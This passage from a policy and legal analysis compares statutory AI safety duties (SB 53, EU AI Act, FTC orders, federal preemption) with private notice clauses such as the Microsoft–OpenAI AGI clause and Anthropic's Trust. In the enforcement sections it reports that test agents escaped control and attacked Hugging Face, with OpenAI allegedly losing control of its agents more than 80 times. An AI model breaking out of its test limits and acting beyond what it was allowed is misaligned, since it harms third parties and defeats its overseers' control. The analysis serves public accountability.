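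The Midas Project's September complaint is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in which it promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not include these tiers. They used ratings from OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which does not assess loss of control.

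OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied. It described the older framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as an explanation of how its practices meet regulatory requirements. That does not explain the missing tiers. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each of the three releases were one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier counted separately.

#### California's lawsuit

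California sued OpenAI under older laws on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law in its caption. It concerns an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents, which lasted about two and a half days in July, and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised such tests. It also says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

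One reason for using older laws may be that SB 53 did not apply. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack and that the law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Under them, a court can order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which SB 53's penalty clause does not provide for. Civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 per violation, but a court may count each misled customer as a violation. If the example company misled 100,000 Californian subscribers, the theoretical maximum would be $250 million, more than nine times the EU maximum. A court would be unlikely to impose that much, because it must also consider how serious the conduct was and what the company can afford.

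*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, but the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Whoever is right, the dispute shows why the EU's power to fine a company for an incomplete answer is useful.

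#### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two rounds of questions about their escaped test agents and received the second set of answers on 24 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). In the second round, it asked how many incidents there had been, how many affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. A Commission spokesman confirmed the exchange but would not publish the number of incidents.

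Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month, though Stanciuc notes that the decision could slip to January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and had not found either company in breach.

Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests, and the outcome may depend on whether it does. 黃 reports that, according to an unnamed Commission official, the Commission would not enforce the Act during tests, but the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so on this view the Act applies to the breach. The Commission could also treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment, which would be a safer argument for models that were already on sale. Both companies' breaches came to light in July, before the Commission could impose fines, so it may have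 to show that a failure continued after 2 August.

The AI Office added 38 enforcement staff over the summer. That is a small number for a body that supervises every leading developer, but it is probably enough to investigate two companies.

#### The FTC's subpoenas

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cannot enforce the state laws or the president's executive order, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

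The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally issues an order that binds the company for up to 20 years, with penalties of more than $50,000 for each later violation. For developers, the order would matter more than the penalties because it could require a safety programme with regular outside assessments, which is more than any state requires before 2028.

### What could remove the state duties

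#### The December 2025 executive order

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considers too burdensome. The order directed the US attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws in court, for instance on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with federal rules. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws. States that have them could lose some federal broadband money under the order.

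The administration argues that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies, especially start-ups, and that one state should not set policy for the whole country. The states can reply that Congress has passed no frontier AI law that theirs could conflict with, and that an executive order cannot repeal a statute. The complaint about fifty sets of rules is also a weak objection to these three laws, because they share most of their text and exempt start-ups from their heaviest duties.

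The states have the better argument on interstate commerce too. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms it affected were in other states. Like that ban, SB 53 treats businesses inside and outside California the same. A year after the order, SB 53 remained in force, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

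#### Preemption by Congress

Congress could block enforcement of the state duties. The Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model, and it defines development as anything a developer does before deployment. Frameworks and internal-use summaries clearly fall within that definition. A transparency report due on the day of release is harder to classify, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that a document from Representative Trahan's office describes all three state laws as ones the bill would "federalize".

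Generally applicable laws would remain in force. California could therefore still bring a case like its suit against OpenAI, which carries large potential penalties, but it could no longer fine a company $1 million for a missing report.

State attorneys general could enforce the federal duties, but the federal government could halt a state's lawsuit by filing its own, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In the same article, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that without federal staff to enforce it the bill would be "just words on paper". The bill's sponsors argue that companies build models in one state and sell them in all fifty, so "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation calls preempting state laws a "generational mistake" that would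 turn the current minimum into a maximum and stop states from responding to new dangers. Some conservatives also object to preemption, including Representative Chip Roy, who called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner article.

Carson's objection is only partly fair, because the draft would add licensed auditors and require reports of some incidents that harmed nobody. But it would also replace New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadline for incident reports with a 15-day one. The bigger weakness is that the draft's transparency and audit duties would expire after three years, along with its preemption of state law and the authority of CAISI, which would license the auditors. Unless Congress renewed these provisions, the states would have to rebuild their own systems just as the federal one ended.

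Congress has been wary of preemption before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The same sponsors' FRONTIER Act would also override the state laws. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's supporters, wanted a committee to take it up in September with added language on containing models during tests. By mid-November Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill, although OpenAI and Anthropic both supported one.

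#### The First Amendment

A developer could also argue that a duty to publish violates its freedom of speech. xAI is already making that argument against a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, xAI claims that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak and the Fifth by forcing it to give up trade secrets. MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) reports that California says the law compels "only the disclosure of factual and commercial information" and no trade secrets, and denies xAI's further claim that the law is too vague. The case went to appeal in 2026, and xAI has also sued Colorado over its AI Act.

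Courts usually let a state require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts about what it sells. They are much more suspicious of laws that make a company express an opinion. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked two such requirements. One made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, and the other made websites assess how their services might harm children.

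SB 53 requires both kinds of disclosure. The dates of a release and a break-in are facts, but a summary of catastrophic risk looks more like the assessment of harm to children that the court rejected. California could reply that companies choose their own thresholds and summarize assessments they have already made, so SB 53 doesn't dictate their conclusions. The law also lets companies redact trade secrets, which weakens any Fifth Amendment claim.

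California's reply seems stronger than the objection, but the 2024 rulings create a real risk that a court would disagree. If a court struck down only the requirement to publish risk summaries, the example company would still have to publish its seven facts and report serious incidents. Its customers would learn which languages the model supports, but not that it had crossed the company's threshold for cyberattacks.

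## Notice clauses in private contracts, compared with legal duties

If Congress or the courts removed the state duties, private contracts might still require the example company to give notice of its model before launch. A cloud provider may want time to prepare its data centres, and an investor may want to know about a model that changes the value of its stake. Leading developers have made agreements of this kind with business partners, trustees, evaluators and one another. Many of the terms are secret, but the public ones can be compared with the law.

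### What a notice clause contains

A notice clause has five parts:

- the event that triggers the notice, such as the end of training or a planned release
- the recipient
- the deadline
- a way to settle disputes, such as a court, an arbitrator or a panel of experts
- the remedy for a late or missing notice, such as a payment or a right to end the contract

The event that triggers notice is usually the hardest part of the clause to write. Both sides can check whether a model has gone on sale, but they could disagree about whether it is "highly capable". The remedy also needs care. If the contract sets none, the recipient can still sue for its losses, but a company that hears about a model a week late may struggle to prove any.

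### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause on artificial general intelligence

The best-known example was in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most things at least as well as people. A declaration that OpenAI had built AGI would have served as a notice that ended many of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

The idea of an AGI clause goes back to Microsoft's investment in July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from there. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a forum post about the deal, quotes OpenAI's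 later explanation that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms did not cover such a system.

The Charter's definition works as a statement of ambition but is a poor trigger for a contract. It does not specify how to measure the value of work, or whether a system would qualify if it outperformed people at most office jobs but could not do manual work such as bricklaying.

#### The $100 billion definition

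In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI in 2023. According to Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. OpenAI's documents for investors put that total at about $100 billion.

A profit figure is easier to apply than the Charter's definition, but this one depended on what OpenAI's systems were able to earn. OpenAI could therefore have relied on a forecast, which Microsoft would have had strong reasons to dispute.

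The test also did not measure danger. A model could help someone attack a power grid long before it could earn $100 billion. The example company has $900 million in revenue, so under a similar test it would have nothing to declare, even though its model has crossed the company's own cyber threshold.

#### The expert panel

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Verification would have had several effects:

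- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would end.
- Microsoft's Azure cloud would no longer be the only one offering OpenAI's models through a programming interface.
- The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would end.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep until 2030.

Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft would therefore have lost much less from a declaration of AGI than under the original deal.

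The panel was a clear improvement, because OpenAI stood to gain financially from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it. But the announcement did not name the panel's members, define AGI or give the panel a deadline.

Other terms in the agreement show how much a private contract can control decisions about models. OpenAI gained the right to release open-weight models that met "requisite capability criteria", which suggests that the earlier contract had restricted such releases. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. OpenAI described these thresholds as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time but gave no figure, whereas the 10^26 FLOP threshold in state law is public.

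#### The end of the clause

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, the two companies issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own deal had not changed. They confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were the same as before, but they did not disclose the definition (OpenAI, 2026).

The clause apparently ended 59 days later. Under terms announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge concluded the same.

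They are very likely right about the payments, which now depend on calendar dates. It is less certain that the whole clause is gone. The October agreement also made Microsoft's rights to research methods depend on the panel, and the April terms that Willison quotes do not mention those rights. The question can't be settled without the contract, which is not public.

The clause might have given the public early notice that a leading developer believed it had built an extraordinary AI system. But the companies could remove the clause without consulting anyone else whenever they preferred a fixed payment schedule.

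#### A veto over a public promise

The 2019 deal also shows how a contract can weaken a promise to the public. In its Charter, OpenAI pledges to stop competing with another developer that comes close to building AGI safely first, and to help it instead, a commitment known as "merge and assist". According to Tech Brew, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made this pledge his top safety demand during the negotiations with Microsoft, but found as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any such merger. People who read only the Charter would have thought that OpenAI was free to honor the pledge.

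### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI also had an arrangement directly about safety. In a paper for Britain's 2023 AI summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes the companies had established in 2021. The board would review any model that reached agreed capability thresholds before its first release or its use in another product. Staff prepared detailed records of the risks, tests and safeguards. The board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4, and Microsoft ran a separate safety review of each product afterwards.

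On paper, this arrangement was stronger than anything US state law requires today. The review came before release, involved a second company with its own experts, and seems to have required the board's approval. But the companies did not publish the thresholds or the board's rules, so outsiders can't tell whether the contract required approval or whether it was only a working practice.

#### The GPT-4 test in India

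In 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without their knowledge or the board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, which drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz also points to a confirmation that the test lacked approval.

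OpenAI's directors were also poorly informed. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, recounts that Sam Altman did not tell them about the Indian test. In the winter of 2022 he also told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

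These accounts come from journalists and former insiders, some of whom had fallen out with Altman, but they agree on the main point about India. The 2023 paper's description of the board does not mention the test. Microsoft's statement that the board had reviewed GPT-4 could be accurate and still give readers too much confidence in the process.

If a company ran the same test today with a model above 10^26 FLOP, it would probably count as a deployment under state law. The developer would have to publish a transparency report before the first Indian user tried the model, but nobody would have to approve the test. The private rule was more demanding, but it reportedly failed on an important early model. A missing public report would have been easier for outsiders to notice than that failure.

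It isn't clear whether the board still operates. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, updated in February 2026, doesn't mention it and has Microsoft's own executives decide whether to deploy a model. This is weak evidence that the board has closed, because the framework mainly covers models that Microsoft develops itself.

### The notice that Anthropic's Trust receives

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It elects a majority of Anthropic's board through a special class of shares, called Class T. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the shares also carry "protective provisions" that require the company to notify the Trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business.

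Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, add that this notice covers key board actions and is given in advance. They were the company's outside lawyers and helped design the Trust. They say the right is in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the founding document a company files with the state.

A sale of the company or a change in its legal form would presumably qualify. An ordinary model release probably would not, because releasing models is the company's normal business. Anthropic also wrote that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. If the example company had copied this arrangement, its trustees might have received no notice of the August launch.

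Under a separate agreement, Anthropic's trustees can still request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, according to Morley and colleagues. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit. The trustees could use this right to get test results that a formal notice would leave out, but only if they know enough to ask for them.

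The directors may be a better source, since they could learn about a dangerous model through their ordinary board work whether or not the Trust received notice. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, names Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. The Trust elected both, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

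#### What the Trust can do with a notice

A notice is only useful if the recipient can act on it. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, the Class T shares carry the power to elect and remove the Class T directors but otherwise have no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article published before the filing, reported that the Trust could also block important decisions, under terms the company had not disclosed.

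Even without a veto, the trustees could replace directors who ignored a serious warning. That threat is stronger than anything a state office can do with an internal-use summary, but replacing directors may take too long to stop a launch a few weeks away.

Other people can also change the Trust's powers. Morley and colleagues describe a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority grows over time. A 2024 forum post, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

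The title of the 2024 post is exaggerated, since electing most of a board is real power. But a right that stockholders can remove protects the public less than a statute does, and those stockholders may have the most to gain from a quick launch.

Outsiders can read part of the arrangement. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, another forum post from 2024, relied on copies of the certificate from the State of Delaware. Anthropic has since amended the certificate, so the exact notice terms from 2023 may have changed. According to loops, the trust agreement itself was not public as of 7 October 2026.

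### Agreements with evaluators and among developers

An evaluator's contract determines what the evaluator can test and what it can tell others afterwards. For example, if METR had not negotiated the right to disclose Anthropic's redactions, readers of its November assessment might not have known that any evidence was missing.

Microsoft describes its use of outside evaluators in more general terms. They sometimes get access to a model through a programming interface, and sometimes only review tests Microsoft has already run. Internal experts who are independent of the team that built the model decide whether to involve outside evaluators. Those evaluators must meet Microsoft's security standards. The company promises to disclose the extent of their involvement "where applicable". The framework does not specify what evaluators may publish or whether they can take a concern to a regulator.

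Every access agreement should answer that last question. Suppose an outside team testing the example model finds on 20 July that a novice could use it to break into a hospital's network. A broad confidentiality clause might stop the team from warning the hospital, or make it hesitate to contact the state. SB 53's whistleblower section would not help, because it does not cover contractors. The team's best protection would be a contract term allowing it to report serious dangers to public authorities.

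Developers also exchange information directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. If one company found a jailbreak that worked on everyone's models, it could warn the others faster than a regulator could, and they could fix it before criminals learned of it.

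The announcement described the kinds of information but did not mention a deadline or a penalty, so it's hard to judge whether a member would break the agreement by staying silent. Competition law also limits what rivals can safely share. A technique for attacking models is easier to defend sharing than launch dates and prices, which could look like collusion. The Forum is therefore a better channel for warnings about flaws than for notice of new models.

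### Contracts and laws on six points

| | Private contract | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who is owed notice? | The other party, such as a cloud partner or a trust | A regulator, the public or both |
| How precise is the event? | Anything from an exact launch date to "AGI" | Exact for training compute, vague for a "substantially modified" model |
| Who can waive or amend it? | Usually the parties, in private | A legislature, or an agency with the power to make rules |
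| Who can enforce it? | The parties and anyone they give that right | The European Commission or a state attorney general |
| What does the public learn? | What the parties announce, leak or have to file | A redacted report in the US states, and perhaps a summary in the EU |
| How fast can it adapt? | As fast as the parties can agree | Usually months or years |

The AGI clause was less precise than the compute thresholds that legislators wrote for the whole industry, although contracts should be more precise than laws because the parties can negotiate every word and know the technology well. The companies chose an event that nobody could define and then spent years changing the test for it. A cloud contract that depends on a launch date would avoid this problem.

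Contracts can change faster than laws, but the difference is smaller than it looks. The expert panel was part of the Microsoft–OpenAI deal for only six months, which is a quick change for a contract worth billions of dollars. But New York replaced the text of its RAISE Act within about three months, and both versions were public. Federal law changes far more slowly, and a contract has a clear advantage when a new capability needs a new rule within days.

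Neither private contracts nor legal duties do much for a person harmed by a model. A patient, for example, could not sue over a late notice to a cloud provider or a missing report under SB 53. But an attorney general is supposed to act on the patient's behalf and has to answer to voters, while a cloud provider's lawyers act for the provider.

The most important difference is that a business partner can release the example company from a notice clause with one email. California's attorney general can decide not to sue the company, but cannot release it from its legal duty to publish.

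### A clause for the example release

Suppose the example company rents its computing from a cloud partner, which asks for 30 days' notice of new models. A short clause might read:

A private contract could require a developer to notify its cloud partner in writing at least 30 days before it first makes a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP available to anyone other than a tester. The notice would have to give the planned release date and any danger threshold in the developer's published framework that the model has crossed. If either changed, the developer would have two working days to correct the notice. An independent expert would have five working days to settle any dispute about whether notice was due. If notice was late, the developer would have to pay $500,000 for each day of delay, and the cloud partner could refuse to host the model until 30 days after it received notice.

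The company's manager times the notice to the public launch on 1 August and sends it on 1 July, a day before the deadline for that launch. But 20 business customers are due to get the model on 15 July, so the notice was due on 15 June and is 16 days late.

Under the fifth paragraph, the company owes $8 million, while the most it could owe for failing to publish a transparency report on 15 July is $3 million across the three states. But the partner may not be able to collect the full $8 million, because US courts generally enforce an agreed payment only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss. If the partner could have expected to lose only about $1 million, because it could rent extra chips at short notice, a court might treat the $8 million as an unlawful penalty and award the partner's actual loss, which would not include anything for the risk to the public.

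The right to refuse hosting is more useful because the partner can use it without going to court. The 30 days from 1 July end on 31 July, so the partner could delay the preview by 16 days, but the public launch would go ahead on time. The company could try to move the preview to another provider, although few have enough spare chips for a large model.

But the partner may not want to refuse. If the preview would bring it $5 million in hosting fees, it would lose money by enforcing the clause. It might accept an apology and a small discount, and nobody outside the two companies would hear about it.

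The clause would also do little to get the most important information to others at risk. In June the company finds that its model has crossed the cyber threshold. The third paragraph requires it to tell the partner, which could then strengthen its own defences. But the partner would have no duty to warn the hospitals and banks that also use its cloud, and a confidentiality clause elsewhere in the contract might forbid the partner from warning them.

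The clause would serve the public better if the company also promised to send each notice to California's Office of Emergency Services at the same time, and if the contract named the state as an intended beneficiary. In American contract law, an intended beneficiary can usually enforce a promise made for its benefit. But the parties can often withdraw that right until the beneficiary has relied on it or sued, so the clause should also bar them from doing so without 60 days' public notice. A cloud partner has little commercial reason to ask for these terms, so they will probably be rare unless the law encourages them.

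### The case for contracts

Contracts can impose review duties years before laws do. Microsoft and OpenAI set up their joint review in 2021, about four years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. During those years, the joint review was one of the few checks on GPT-4 by anyone outside OpenAI.

A business partner can also know more than a regulator. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's supercomputers, so Microsoft could see the scale of a training run without waiting for a notice. Unlike most state offices, it had engineers who could read the test results and question them.

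Contracts are less limited by borders than laws are. A promise between two American companies can cover a test in India, a launch in Brazil and a data centre in Norway, whereas each law applies only where there is a link to its own territory. The parties can also agree to cover a model that falls below every legal threshold, such as a small, specialised model trained on biological data.

These advantages depend on a partner that wants to use its rights. In the Indian case, the partner with the expertise and worldwide reach reportedly ignored the review.

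### The case against relying on them

Companies write contracts to protect their own interests. The AGI clause mainly determined who would own and profit from OpenAI's technology. That is a legitimate subject for a contract, but the clause drew so much attention that people could easily mistake it for a safety measure.

The contract's AGI threshold was also far too high for a safety measure. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* pointed out that a system could cause a catastrophe before it reached AGI. The post said OpenAI seemed to have to share its models with Microsoft until AGI was reached, which would make Microsoft's caution as important as OpenAI's, but the terms were too opaque to confirm this.

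Notice can also give the recipient a commercial advantage. Since October 2025, Microsoft has been free to build AGI on its own or with others. A cloud provider with its own models would learn a competitor's launch date a month early and could rush out a rival product. The developer would therefore have good reason to demand strict confidentiality, which would leave the public knowing even less.

The notice terms in a private contract depend on the parties' bargaining power, not on how dangerous the model is. A start-up that needs one provider's chips may have to accept any clause it is offered, while a developer with several cloud providers competing for its business could refuse to give notice at all.

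Microsoft didn't treat private review as enough. In the 2023 paper that described the joint board, it also supported a globally coordinated licensing regime for highly capable models. This position was partly self-interested, because a large company can cope with licensing more easily than its smaller rivals, but it would still be an odd position for a company that thought contracts were enough.

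### How laws and contracts can support each other

The simplest way for a law to build on contracts is to make companies publish them. US securities law already does some of this. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 33 exhibits became public when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. They showed that Amazon had capped its stake at 12% and that Google could make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Investors need these facts, but a rule aimed at model releases could require developers to summarise any contract that lets a partner receive notice of a model, or delay or veto its release.

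The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to disclose outside influence over a release decision, and a joint board that reviews models before launch would seem to count as such influence.

A law could also use private notices to alert regulators. If the example company tells its cloud partner on 15 June that a model is coming, it could easily copy the message to a state office. The law could require companies to tell the responsible authority about a dangerous capability no later than they tell any business partner, which would add little work. Legislators would need to limit this rule to serious risks so that officials do not receive routine sales presentations. They should also make confidentiality clauses unenforceable against an evaluator who reports a grave danger to a public authority.

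Private rules can borrow from the law in turn. Microsoft's framework, which is a company policy and not a contract, applies to any model covered by frontier model duties such as those in the EU, California and New York. It also copies the EU guidelines' thresholds for fine-tuned models, including the lower threshold for models whose original compute is unknown.

According to the change log, Microsoft made these revisions after the EU Code and the two state laws were final. The company also added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks, but it was still studying how to test models for them and what level of risk to accept. Legal duties can quickly bring a subject into a private document, even when no test for it exists yet.

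Customers can use the law in the same way. One of the example company's 20 preview customers could ask the company to promise that it has published every report SB 53 requires and will tell the customer about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. If the company broke the promise, the customer could end the contract or sue for its losses, rights that SB 53 does not give customers.

The contract's wording would matter if Congress blocked the state laws. A promise to comply with "SB 53 as in force" might then require very little. A contract that copied the duties into its own text would probably survive, because the draft Great American AI Act would stop states from enforcing certain laws but is not aimed at promises between companies. The customer would still get its notice within 72 hours, even if California got none.
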